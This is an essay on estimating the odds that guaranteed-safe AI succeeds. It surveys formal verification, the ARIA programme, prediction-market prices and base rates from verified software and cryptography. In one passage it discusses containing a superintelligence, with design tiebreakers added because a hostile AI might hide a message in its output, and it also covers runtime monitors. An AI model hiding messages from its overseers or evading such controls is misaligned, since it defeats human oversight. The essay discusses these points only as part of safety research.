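# Estimating the probability that guaranteed-safe AI will succeed

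## What guaranteed-safe AI promises and why its odds matter

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of AI safety research programmes that aim to build AI systems with checkable, quantitative guarantees about their effects. An example is a proof that the chance of a system causing a defined kind of harm stays below one in ten thousand. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named the family in a position paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and argued that several proposals from different researchers share one basic design.

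Developers currently judge an AI system mostly by testing it. They feed it inputs, look for bad outputs and try to train those away. Dalrymple and colleagues object that testing can reveal faults but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. The position paper uses civil engineering as its model. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory of structures.

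Researchers disagree about whether anyone can do the same for a powerful AI system operating in the open world, and funders have to decide whether to pay for the attempt before that is settled.

### A proof about a program

Guaranteed-safe AI builds on an older technique called formal verification, which proves mathematically that a design or program satisfies a specification. Without it, someone testing a program that returns the larger of two whole numbers would try some pairs, such as 3 and 5, 5 and 3, and −2 and 0. If each number takes up 64 bits, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible pairs, which is too many to test them all.

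Someone verifying the program first defines "the larger" as an output that is at least as big as each input and equal to one of them. If the first number is at least as big as the second, the program returns the first, which meets both conditions. If the first number is smaller, the program returns the second, which also meets both. Every pair of inputs falls under one of these cases, so a few lines of reasoning cover all 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs.

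The same example shows how a flawless proof can be useless. If the specification omits the condition that the output must equal one of the inputs, a program that always returns the largest number the machine can store will pass, because that number is never smaller than either input.

Real programs need far longer proofs, which are hard to find because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length. Checking a proof is easy, and Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, cite a proof checker for the mathematical language Metamath that is only 300 lines of code. This matters for AI safety because people can let an untrusted AI search for proofs and trust only the small checker. The search has also become easier. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reported that the success rate of automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in one year.

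### The three components

A program that compares two numbers has no effect on anything outside the computer. An AI system that runs a power grid does, and no proof about its outputs alone can establish that nobody will lose power to a ventilator. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require three components:

- a **world model**, a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings;
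- a **safety specification**, a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable;
- a **verifier**, the procedure that produces or checks evidence that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

Advocates often use power grids as an example. Suppose an AI controller decides from minute to minute how much each power station should produce. The world model describes the stations, lines and batteries, how the flow of current responds to each command, and how demand varies. The model assigns probabilities to some quantities, such as demand on a January evening. Where nobody can justify a probability, the modeller can allow a range of behaviour, and the proof has to hold for everything in that range. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human conduct this way. They also want the model to include every future effect that bears on the specification, and to err on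 the side of caution.

For the safety specification, Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, offers a template. In words, it reads:

P(the AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing) < 10⁻⁴

An engineer would have to define "harm" in terms the grid model can express, perhaps as a hospital losing power for more than a certain number of minutes. Comparing the AI's actions with doing nothing makes sense if other equipment already keeps the grid running and the AI only adjusts it. If the AI is the only controller, doing nothing would black out the country, so nearly any conduct would satisfy the inequality, including conduct that could kill people.

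The verifier must establish that the inequality holds. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 rewriting of Dalrymple's thesis, Ammann concedes that directly proving that a neural network keeps a grid stable may be infeasible. The alternative is a certificate, a compact mathematical object whose existence implies the property. The classic kind is a Lyapunov function, which in effect measures how disturbed the grid is and is lowest at the steady state. If the measure falls from every disturbed state that the model allows, the grid always settles. AI can find such a function, which is much easier to check than to find.

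Dalrymple and colleagues also want safeguards after deployment. A monitor compares readings from the real grid with the world model's predictions, and if they diverge, a simpler backup controller takes over. In one version that Dalrymple describes, the verifier checks before each action that the backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards.

### How much the guarantee covers

Every such guarantee is relative to the world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) describes how engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software of the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They could rule out failures from bugs in the code, but the proof did not cover a short circuit, a defective transistor or the physics of the landing itself.

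Dalrymple and colleagues put the dependence on the model into a small formula. Suppose that the world model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each time step, and that the proof covers n steps. A system with a proof of safety inside the model will then be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

As a hypothetical example, if the grid controller acts once a minute and ε is one in a million, the formula gives 99.86% over a day (n = 1,440) but only 59% over a year (n = 525,600). The proof is unchanged, but the model has more chances to be wrong. Even over a day, model error can add about 0.14% of risk, roughly fourteen times the 0.01% that the specification allows. The growth of this risk over time is one reason advocates prefer short guarantees that need renewal. The main technical dispute in the field is how small ε can be made for a very complex system.

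The guarantee can also allow for some chance of failure. Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, distinguishes a yes-or-no proof (two subsystems will never run at the same time) from a proof of a bound (the chance that a component gets hotter than 15°C is at most 1%). A weaker kind of guarantee is an estimate that would converge on a correct bound if the computation ran for long enough. Ben Goldhaber, a co-author of the position paper, also used power infrastructure as his example on The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, with a one-in-a-million chance of going outside the specification.

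The position paper ranks verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Level 0 has no quantitative guarantee. Levels 1 to 5 are forms of testing, from ad hoc trials to automated tools that search inside the system for ways to break it. At Levels 6 and 7, the procedure would cover every possible input if it ran forever, which gives little assurance to an operator with a deadline. Level 8 adds a way to tell how much remains unchecked after a finite run. Level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, with a proof of zero failures within the model as a special case. Level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues hold that strong guarantees need Level 8 or above, but their definition of guaranteed-safe AI also admits guarantees that hold only in the limit. People who give different odds for "guaranteed-safe AI" may well have different levels in mind.

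### The parties

David Dalrymple, a software engineer who goes by "davidad", launched the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme is backed by £59m and has since changed direction. Nora Ammann, who coordinated the position paper with Goldhaber, now directs the programme, and Dalrymple advises it. Goldhaber worked at FAR AI, which tries to launch new AI safety agendas.

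Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, make the boldest claims. Their 2023 manifesto calls mathematical proof "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most things). Yoshua Bengio, a machine-learning researcher in Montreal, works on a more cautious version. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, he describes a system that would calculate an upper bound on the risk of each proposed action on the spot and use it to reject dangerous ones.

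Andrew Dickson, a critic, argues that proofs concern symbols and that nobody will soon obtain strong ones about the physical world. Another critic, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool with about a million users. In a comment under Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024), a list of projects for the field, he says he turned down an offer to co-author the position paper. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he objects to over-claiming but still wants safety research to include formal verification.

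### Why a small probability can decide the matter

All of these people could want the work funded without thinking it will probably succeed. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) argued for "hits-based giving", in which a funder accepts that most grants will fail because a few enormous successes should make up for the rest. He was open to funding work with a more than 90% chance of failure. In an example from *Hits-Based Giving*, a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths is as good as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing.

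If a project costs C and success is worth V, it breaks even when the probability of success is C/V. Suppose, for illustration, that a guaranteed-safe AI programme costs £100 million and success would be worth £10 billion. The break-even probability is then 1%. Two people can both think the programme will probably fail and still disagree about whether to fund it. Someone who puts the odds at 10% expects £1 billion of value and should fund the programme, and perhaps several others like it. Someone who puts them at 0.01% expects £1 million, a hundredth of the cost, and should not fund it.

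A funder can always justify a grant with a 0.01% chance of success by assuming a larger payoff. If success also made human extinction less likely, the funder might value it a thousand times as much, and the grant would again seem worth making. But the decision would then depend on whether the true probability is 0.01% or 0.0001%, and it is hard to see how anyone could learn from experience to tell those apart. Coefficient Giving's staff suspect that their models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and they treat uncertainty as a practical reason to lean towards safer grants, even when a riskier one has a higher estimated value.

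The literature contains few estimates of this probability, even though so much depends on it. Ammann's reply to the critics is typical. She argues that the approach deserves serious investment, not that it will definitely succeed, and she gives no number for either claim. On the invented figures above, any probability comfortably over 1% would fit her position. Dickson wants readers to be "extremely skeptical" of strong guarantees in the near term. Someone who put the odds at 3% could agree with both of them, though Dickson also calls the obstacles show-stoppers, which suggests odds below 3%. Hatfield-Dodds has come closer to a figure by offering bets, but on particular projects and not on the whole enterprise. Readers must therefore infer the odds these people actually hold from the steps of their arguments, surveys on related questions, and what they have been willing to stake or spend.

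## Deciding which outcome counts as success

In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple said that the tools from the research he had started at ARIA were on schedule, and that he expected usable ones by the end of 2027. He also said it was too late for the plan they belonged to. Both judgments can be right, because the plan requires more than finished software. Everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous must agree to use AI only through such software before anyone deploys a dangerous superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people). His estimate of "the probability that guaranteed-safe AI succeeds" could therefore have been high or near zero, depending on whether success meant finishing the tools or carrying out the plan.

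Much of the spread between people's odds has this source.

### Five things people call success

The outcomes that people count as success can be roughly ordered by difficulty, from one that engineers have already achieved to one that many researchers think is impossible. Each outcome needs a test that someone outside the project could apply.

| Rung | Success event | Test for an outsider |
|---|---|---|
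| 1 | Verified software components | Anyone can download a component that real products use, rerun the proof checker and confirm that the component meets a published specification. |
| 2 | Large critical programs verified | The same check works for a whole operating system, messaging app or control program, and the checked code is the code that users run. |
| 3 | A guaranteed controller deployed in one physical domain | A named operator serves real customers with an AI controller and publishes the world model, safety specification and numerical bound. Independent engineers recheck the proof and compare a year of readings with the model. |
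| 4 | A guarantee that gates what frontier AI may do in such domains | One of the most capable AI systems of the day can act in the domain, or supply designs for it, only when a verifier passes the output. Auditors submit unsafe outputs and the verifier rejects them. |
| 5 | Guarantees that hold for general, superhuman AI | The bound covers everything the system can do, in every domain. Independent teams recheck the proof and search the world model for a missing route to catastrophe without finding one. |

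Engineers reached rung 1 years ago. According to the background notes to the Manifold betting question *Will formal verification become "mainstream" before 2031?*, the proof for seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script for 8,700 lines of code. A forecast about verified components therefore has to be about how much work they take or how many there are. AI is already reducing the work. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reported that AI could write a program together with its proof on 82% of test problems in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. These scores don't measure the chance that guaranteed-safe AI will work. His team is also trying to verify the messaging app Signal, which would count for rung 2 if the proof covered the whole app and not just its encryption.

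ARIA now aims mainly at these two rungs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis V2* describes an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents would use to produce formally verified artifacts at unprecedented speed and scale. The programme still funds real-world applications and theory for modelling more kinds of system, so it has not given up on physical domains. But someone who gives "Safeguarded AI" higher odds now than in 2024 may simply be judging it by these lower rungs.

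Dalrymple describes rung 4 most clearly in StationLM's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), a transcript of the July interview. Engineers keep a superintelligence in a secure container and give it only problems written in the language of the world model, such as designing a face mask with a certain cost, weight and efficiency. Because a hostile AI might hide a message in the design, the engineers add a ranked list of perhaps fifty tiebreakers, such as the smoothest shape and the most uniform curvature, until only one design can be best. The AI has to prove that its answer is that design, so it can only give that answer or refuse. Dalrymple estimates that tasks of this kind generate 5–12% of GDP. This figure is again not a probability, but it shows how far apart the top two rungs are, since complete success with the container would leave at least 88% of the economy without a guarantee of this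 kind.

Tegmark and Omohundro want rung 5, where chips would run only programs that come with a proof of safety, and DNA synthesisers, drones and chip factories would have the same kind of safeguard. A terrorist trying to release an AI-designed virus would then be blocked at every stage, from designing the virus to spreading it by drone. This needs a global industry standard as well as a great deal of mathematics. It is also the hardest outcome to test from outside, because a proof with an important omission would look just like a sound one until the omission led to a failure.

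Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives the five rungs chances of 99%, 70%, 30%, 8% and 1% by 2035. These estimates are consistent with each other, and she could truthfully quote any of them when asked how likely guaranteed-safe AI is to succeed. The chances should fall from rung 3 to rung 5, since each of those outcomes roughly includes the one below it. Rung 2 is an exception because an operator might certify a small grid controller even if nobody ever verifies a large program.

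### Dates, conditions, adoption and counterfactuals

A rung also needs a deadline to be a complete event. In 2022 Dalrymple expected his plan to take 5 to 10 years, which meant 2027 to 2032. Dalrymple recalls that Conor Leahy, who founded the AI safety company Conjecture, said 30 to 60 years and thought the plan hopeless. Neither man gave a probability. Someone can think that 5 to 10 years is the most likely duration and still see a large chance that the work never finishes.

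The deadline for success may also need to be the arrival of a dangerous superintelligence rather than a calendar date, because the original plan was meant to prevent such a system from being deployed. Dalrymple thinks the research is roughly on schedule but would have needed to be ready by now. His probability of success by 2032 could therefore have stayed the same while his probability of success before superintelligence fell sharply.

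When the interviewer asked whether he thought the plan was technically infeasible, he said he meant politically infeasible. He believes that if AI development paused, people could build sound safety cases for narrow uses in which humans can reliably audit the specification, but he no longer expects a pause. China is trying to end its dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make the most advanced chips, and he thinks this alone gives the Chinese leadership enough reason to keep racing. His probability that engineers could build the system should therefore differ from his probability that everyone who matters will use it. A commenter on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, Charbel and Gabin's in-depth explanation of the 2022 plan, doubts that science can supply a good enough model within realistic computing limits, that anyone can prove the relevant properties, and that the plan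 is politically feasible.

The probability of success depends on whether the estimate assumes that somebody makes a serious attempt. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a well-funded international effort would have a 30% chance of success, that there is a 10% chance of such an effort, and that no other effort could succeed. An outside forecaster should then estimate 3%, while a government deciding whether to launch the effort should use 30%. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, his 2022 outline of the plan, Dalrymple wrote that it would work if a list of hypotheses held. He added that a false hypothesis would come to light before deployment, so the attempt would end as "a flop rather than a catastrophe". A funder should consider this claim about how bad failure would be, but it shouldn't raise the estimated probability of success.

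Funders also need to know what would have happened without them. Dalrymple calls the secure container the easy part, because competition and espionage already push AI companies towards better security. A grant for containers could therefore meet its goal without making any difference. If a grant raises the chance of some outcome from 55% to 60% (again an invented example), its effect is the increase of five percentage points.

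In the same interview, Dalrymple says his probability of an AI catastrophe has fallen from 70-something percent in 2022 to below 5%. He attributes the fall to newer models that seem to him to be getting wiser. Proofs have little to do with it, so the number isn't an estimate of whether guaranteed-safe AI will succeed, though people could easily mistake it for one. If he is right, a perfect guarantee could once have removed more than 70 percentage points of risk and can now remove fewer than five. The value of success would then have fallen by a factor of at least fourteen, even if its probability hasn't changed.

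### Prices from a betting site

The question nearest to rung 3 is *Will a gatekeeper be deployed in the real world by EoY 2025?* on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions and the price of a question serves as the crowd's probability. In ARIA's original plan, a gatekeeper allows an AI's proposed action only if it is safe to within a set threshold. The question's author was willing to count any reasonably public company that used a gatekeeper for quality assurance in an industry with actual customers.

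One user asked whether the AI had to be advanced, since in the extreme case a thermostat might qualify. The question's author replied that it did not, but that its creators had to acknowledge ARIA's programme or Dalrymple's ideas. A trivial factory check with that acknowledgement would have resolved the question as "yes", but an excellent grid controller without it would not. The question's description also has the gatekeeper simulating each action, which Dalrymple regards as a common misunderstanding. In his view, a world model lets someone prove a statement such as "the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1%" rather than play out the future.

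In June 2025, six traders on Manifold gave commercial deployment by the end of the year a 66% chance. The question ended the year at 15%, with ten traders. A companion question, *Will a gatekeeper proof of concept be at least informally published* by the middle of 2025, accepted even toy problems. It stood at 88% in April, with three traders, and closed at 1%. So in June, traders on one question thought commercial deployment was likely within six months, just as traders on the other were about to give up on a published toy example. The two forecasts do not strictly contradict each other, but it would be hard to find anyone who believed both. Manifold advertises that its forecasts fall on average within four percentage points of the true probability, but an average over the whole site is no reason to trust a question with six traders.

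The "mainstream" question about formal verification stood at 17% in May 2026. It resolves "yes" if a proof language such as Lean or Dafny enters the top ten of the TIOBE index, a monthly popularity ranking of programming languages, before 2031. This measures adoption by programmers, so the question could resolve "no" even if AI agents wrote and checked proofs for most of the world's critical software, because they could do so without many people learning Lean.

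In April 2025, traders put Manifold's *Conditional on safe AGI being developed, will there be significant mathematical results* proving its safety at 24%. The question resembles rung 5, but the 24% is conditional on somebody having built safe AGI. If the chance of that were 40%, for illustration, the chance of safe AGI with the mathematics to match would be just under 10%. The question's author also declined to define AGI and set a low bar for the mathematics. Researchers would only have to understand AI safety about as well as mathematicians understood P versus NP, a famous problem on which they had many partial results and no proof. The 24% therefore includes cases in which nobody has proved that the AGI is safe.

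### The Longterm Wiki's 1–5%

The most direct estimate for the whole approach comes from Longterm Wiki, which gives a 1–5% chance that provable AI will be the dominant approach when transformative AI arrives. Transformative AI here means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. *About This Wiki* describes the site as a tool to help funders, researchers and policymakers decide where to put additional money or time.

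The wiki's range is for a much narrower outcome than a funder might assume. Guaranteed-safe AI has to work, be ready by an unspecified date, and beat every rival. A true figure of 2% could mean a 20% chance that the approach works in time and a 10% chance that it then becomes dominant, or a 2% chance that it works and a certainty that everyone then adopts it. These are very different views of the research, and the wiki's range fits both. If the range is right, the chance that the approach works is at least as high, because an approach that never works is unlikely to dominate. But the range doesn't limit the chance of a guaranteed controller for a power grid, which could be a great success while most AI developers carried on as before.

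"Dominant" is also vague. It could refer to most AI systems, most spending, or the few most powerful systems. An outsider would need to know which before settling a bet.

A derivation would help with all of this. It might name the past technologies behind the estimate, or give a probability for each step and multiply them. Readers have good reason to look for one before they use the number. Claude, Anthropic's language model, writes the wiki, and the site's creator warns that a percentage without a citation may well be Claude's guess. The creator also describes the project as early and experimental, and says a basic page costs about $3 to $6 to generate. A guess by a language model has some value, but it probably reflects the general mood of what people have written on the subject. A reader who already knows that writing and treats the wiki's figure as a further opinion may be counting the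 same views twice.

### The odds on record

The table lists these figures with the main verbal judgements and one bet. Their placement on the rungs is approximate because hardly any of the speakers defined an event precisely enough to place it exactly.

| Speaker | Date | Event | Rung | Stated odds | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* | 2022 | The hypotheses behind his plan hold | 4–5 | "all quite plausible" | Words |
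| Dalrymple, recalled in StationLM | 2022 | His plan is ready for use | 4–5 | 5–10 years | Duration |
| Leahy, as Dalrymple recalls in StationLM | After the 2022 plan | The same | 4–5 | 30–60 years | Duration |
| Tegmark and Omohundro | 2023 | Provably safe AGI is technically feasible | 5 | "soon" | Words |
| Commenter on Charbel and Gabin | Undated | One narrow technical part of Dalrymple's plan works | Below 3 | "plausibly works" | Words |
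| Dickson | 2024 | Strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term | 4–5 | "extremely skeptical" | Words |
| Hatfield-Dodds | 2024 | A provably secure lock | Nearest to 3 | Odds offered | Bet |
| Manifold | April to mid-2025 | A gatekeeper prototype, toys included, by mid-2025 | Below 3 | 88%, then 1% | Number |
| Manifold | June to end of 2025 | A gatekeeper in commercial use by the end of 2025 | 3, loosely | 66%, then 15% | Number |
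| Manifold | April 2025 | Significant safety mathematics, if safe AGI exists | 5, loosely | 24% | Number |
| Manifold | May 2026 | A proof language in the TIOBE top ten before 2031 | 1–2, adoption only | 17% | Number |
| Longterm Wiki | Undated | Provable AI dominant when transformative AI arrives | 4–5, with adoption | 1–5% | Number |
| Dalrymple, in StationLM | July 2026 | Useful world-modelling tools by the end of 2027 | Groundwork for 3 | "on track" | Words |
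| Dalrymple, in StationLM | July 2026 | The original plan, with worldwide adoption, in time | 4–5 | "too late" | Words |

No proponent in the table gives a percentage for any rung. Every percentage comes from the wiki or from a play-money question with ten or fewer traders. Averaging the percentages would make no sense because they are for different events, such as the popularity of Lean (17%) and the dominance of provable AI (1–5%).

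### Why the words don't convert

Turning the proponents' words into numbers is an unreliable way to fill the gap. Tegmark and Omohundro write in their abstract that provably safe AGI "will soon be technically feasible". Later in the paper, they write that, if current trends continue, people "may soon" routinely use AI to prove the properties of programs. A reader who scored "will" at 90% and "may" at 50% would conclude that they think rung 5 is more likely than rung 1. They surely don't think that, since abstracts tend to make stronger claims than the papers they summarize. "Soon" also has no date, so no amount of elapsed time can conclusively prove them wrong.

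Dalrymple's "all quite plausible" is even harder to convert into a probability, because it covers several hypotheses that must all hold. "Quite plausible" could ordinarily mean 80% or 50%. If there were five independent hypotheses, the probability that they all hold would be 33% at 80% each and 3% at 50% each.

When people repeat a favourable judgement, they can also leave out what it was about. The commenter who wrote "plausibly works" was referring to one narrow piece of technical machinery. They were not particularly compelled by the rest of the plan and hoped the piece would be useful mostly in other ways. Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* describes "a potential positive scenario" in which groups adapt Meta's Llama 4 model in 2025 to generate verified software and hardware, but it does not estimate how likely this is. The one probability it quotes nearby, 29%, is Manifold's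 price at the time for an AI "warning shot" before 20 October 2026.

Sceptics' words are no easier to interpret. Someone who gives proof-based safety a "slim chance" has probably ruled out 60%, but might mean 5% or one in ten thousand. Of those two, only 5% is above the 1% chance at which the hypothetical £100 million programme breaks even.

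## Choosing past projects to compare it with

A forecaster can estimate a project's chances from how often similar projects succeeded. The similar projects form a reference class, and the share that succeeded is the base rate. This method doesn't require understanding the project in detail, but someone has to decide which past projects count as similar.

The raw share is misleading when the class is small. If three projects out of three succeeded, it is 100%, and nobody should be certain about the fourth. A common correction, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is

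(successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

The formula comes from treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely at first, updating on the record, and taking the average. In effect, the forecaster adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) lists eight pieces of software that researchers had formally verified, including an operating-system kernel, a compiler and a web browser. Two were practical products and six were research prototypes. The estimate for a ninth project is (2 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 30%, if success means a practical product, and 90% if it means finishing the proof, since all eight did that.

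Both figures are probably too high, because researchers rarely write papers about proofs they gave up on. Suppose there were also 40 abandoned projects (an invented number). Counting them would lower the estimate for a practical product from 30% to 6% and the estimate for a finished proof from 90% to 18%, even though nothing about guaranteed-safe AI had changed.

### Verified software and the people who attacked it

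The two practical products on the list are seL4 and CompCert. By 2017 the proof of the seL4 kernel had grown to about 480,000 lines. The team spent 20 person-years on verification, 11 on the proof itself and nine on improving the tools, and another two on design and programming. They proved that the code does what its specification requires and that it can keep programs on the same machine from interfering with each other. They also proved that the translation into machine code preserved the program's meaning, so nobody has to trust the compiler. In a standard speed test, seL4 took 227 processor cycles and an unverified rival took 206.

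CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates human-written code into machine code. Xavier Leroy proved that its translations preserve the meaning of the original program. The code and proof together come to 42,000 lines and took three person-years. John Regehr, a programming-language researcher, later tested C compilers with random programs and reported 325 bugs, some in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in a part that Leroy had not verified and in the model of the hardware. Regehr's team spent six processor-years trying to make CompCert produce wrong code, and by the end it was the only compiler they had tested in which they could find no such errors.

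Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons why seL4 took so much more work. First, a compiler consists of separate passes that researchers can verify one at a time, while the parts of a kernel depend heavily on each other. Second, a correct compiler is easy to specify, because its output has to mean the same as its input, and a kernel has no such brief specification. The second reason is discouraging for guaranteed-safe AI, because the safe behaviour of an AI system is presumably harder to specify than that of a kernel.

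The best test of verified software against determined attackers comes from HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Professional hackers with full access to the source code first spent six weeks attacking several vehicles and found serious weaknesses in every one. They could take over a quadcopter in flight and lock out its operator. Researchers then spent 16 months rebuilding the quadcopter's software, with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that the new software was immune to a large family of memory errors and would drop any message without valid credentials. The hackers had another six weeks to attack it and failed to break in.

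In the next phase, the researchers put seL4 on the quadcopter and on a Boeing helicopter that can carry two pilots. This time the hackers started with full control of an unverified section of the system, which ran a camera application. They destroyed the application during a flight, but the quadcopter kept flying normally, and they never broke out of that section on either vehicle.

All three attempts to break into verified vehicles failed, so Laplace's rule gives the next such vehicle an 80% chance of resisting an attack. But the three tests shared much of their software and methods. If they count as one trial, the estimate is 67%. The researchers also assumed that the hardware worked and that attackers had no physical access, and their proofs did not protect against radio jamming.

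HACMS came closest to a guaranteed-safe AI system in its last phase, when the researchers added a verified monitor that overrides the rest of the software if the aircraft is about to leave a permitted area. In demonstrations, neither a disloyal maintenance worker nor a booby-trapped camera could send the helicopter outside that area. The monitor resembles the backup controllers that Dalrymple and colleagues want. The project falls short of rung 3 (a guaranteed controller deployed in one physical domain) because the helicopter had no paying customers and nobody published a bound on the probability of harm. The specification was also about as simple as a physical one can be, requiring only that the aircraft stay inside a boundary.

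Project Everest is harder to score. Starting in 2016, researchers at Microsoft, the French institute Inria and several universities tried to build a verified replacement for the software behind HTTPS, which protects web traffic. Firefox and the Linux kernel adopted some of their cryptographic code, but browsers still run a mostly unverified stack. Adding Everest to the eight systems above raises the estimate for a practical product from 30% to 36% if it counts as a success, and lowers it to 27% if it counts as a failure. Guaranteed-safe AI could easily end the same way, producing some useful components but not the full system.

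Since ARIA funds Safeguarded AI, a forecaster might also want the success rate of ambitious programmes at agencies like DARPA. There seems to be no documented rate that uses a single definition of success. One would be hard to compile because a programme can meet its technical goals without achieving its wider aims. HACMS met its technical goals, for example, but its organisers also hoped that the military would start to require proofs from its suppliers. DARPA also chose HACMS partly because seL4 and CompCert already existed, which gave it some confidence that the work could succeed. A programme that starts without such precedents belongs in a class of projects with a lower success rate.

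### Cryptographers' long search for definitions

For almost fifty years, cryptographers have been trying to prove that their systems are secure. *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, an analysis from the AI safety institute MIRI, describes several of their failures. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could break his encryption system could also factor very large numbers, which mathematicians believed to be infeasible. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break it much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message the attacker had chosen. Rabin's theorem was correct, but his definition of an attack did not include this one.

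In 1998, 19 years after Rabin's proof, Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early version of the RSA system by studying the error messages returned after failed attacks. Other attackers measure a device's power consumption or the radiation it gives off, which security proofs usually ignore. The proof can also be wrong. Boldyreva and colleagues presented a "provably secure" signature scheme in 2007, and two years later Hwang and colleagues broke it. The four-page proof contained an error that nobody had noticed. A computer proof checker would have caught that error, but it would have accepted Rabin's proof and the incomplete definition.

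Wei Dai, who wrote the popular cryptography library Crypto++, applied this history to AI in a comment on Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI*. He wrote that cryptographers took decades to define and refine concepts that seem much simpler than those *Provably Safe AI* proposes to formalize, and that they still make such mistakes. He expects proofs about advanced AI to be more error-prone, and he doesn't expect researchers to have decades to improve their methods. Dai added that his experience of the field was more than ten years old and asked for more recent views.

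Omohundro replied that AI-driven attacks on voting, banking and communications are coming anyway, and that clever attackers will exploit the gaps unless defenders have formal rules. That is a good reason to start the work, but it doesn't address Dai's doubt about whether anyone can get the definitions right in time.

Cryptography may be too favourable a comparison. Dai argued in a 2012 post, *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, that the economics of security favour the attacker in every field except cryptography. If even cryptographers needed decades, an estimate of 5 to 10 years for rung 4 or 5 looks optimistic.

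Their experience matters less for rung 3, because power engineers already agree on what voltage and frequency a grid should have, and usually nobody is trying to trick the controller. AI might also shorten the search for definitions by looking for attacks that a definition leaves out.

### Why programmers rarely prove anything

Alan Turing published a proof about a program in 1949. Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* says people have known how to write provably correct software since then, but concedes that developers still rarely do so. A forecaster could take these 75 years of rare use as evidence that strong proofs are impractical, or that hardly anyone has tried.

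Omohundro prefers the second reading. In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, discuss it and reuse it. They said proofs about programs are too long and dull for anyone to treat that way. They also thought ease of verification should not dominate programming language design. Omohundro says the paper set computer science back by decades, and he blames the attitude behind it for today's buggy and insecure infrastructure.

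One paper is unlikely to have had so large an effect, because formal methods kept their supporters, some at wealthy institutions with a strong interest in reliable software. *Conference Report*, an account of a 1995 meeting on computer assurance, describes a NASA programme for bringing formal methods into practice, as well as work on proving the security of Air Force command centres.

Cost explains more of why formal verification wasn't used more widely. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods. In 2017 the tools that gave the strongest guarantees could handle programs of around 100,000 lines. A company that waited for a proof could lose its market to a competitor that didn't, and companies rarely had to pay for the damage their bugs caused.

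Methods that take less work did spread. Facebook's tool Infer checks a programmer's change in less than ten minutes and blocks it until the programmer has dealt with any problems. To run this fast, it proves only weak properties, such as the absence of one common kind of crash. Amazon's engineers adopted a method for checking the designs of their distributed systems because testing misses one-in-a-million events, which happen in those systems every second.

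If cost was the main obstacle, the history of slow adoption is becoming less relevant as AI makes proofs cheaper. Omohundro accepts that this history is some evidence of big challenges, but expects stronger attackers and AI that is better at math to change the situation. Even with cheaper proofs, though, someone would still have to write the specification, and developers who aren't liable for bugs would still have little reason to ask for one.

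### Does engineering come before theory?

A broader class includes technologies other than software. Some people argue that engineering usually comes before theory, so past technologies are evidence against a plan that needs a mathematical theory of safe AI before deployment. Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, tried to build this class and found that it did not settle the question.

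Several of his cases support the argument. Central banks existed centuries before macroeconomics, and people gambled for millennia before anyone worked out probability theory. Codebreakers cracked the German Enigma cipher without formal information theory, though the theory followed within a decade. Computing is evidence against the argument, because Gödel, Church and Turing developed its theory decades before anyone built a modern processor. Roman engineers could have used Archimedes' theory of pressure to build aqueducts, but it is unclear whether the theory helped them.

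Theory came first in one of the four cases other than the aqueducts, so Laplace's rule gives a probability of 33%. If the aqueducts count as a second case of theory coming first, it gives 43%. Neither figure deserves much weight, because Dougherty chose the cases that came to mind. The long history of gambling without probability theory is also weak evidence about safety, because a gambler who misjudges the odds loses only money, and others can learn from the mistake. Advocates of guaranteed-safe AI worry about a failure that nobody would be able to learn from.

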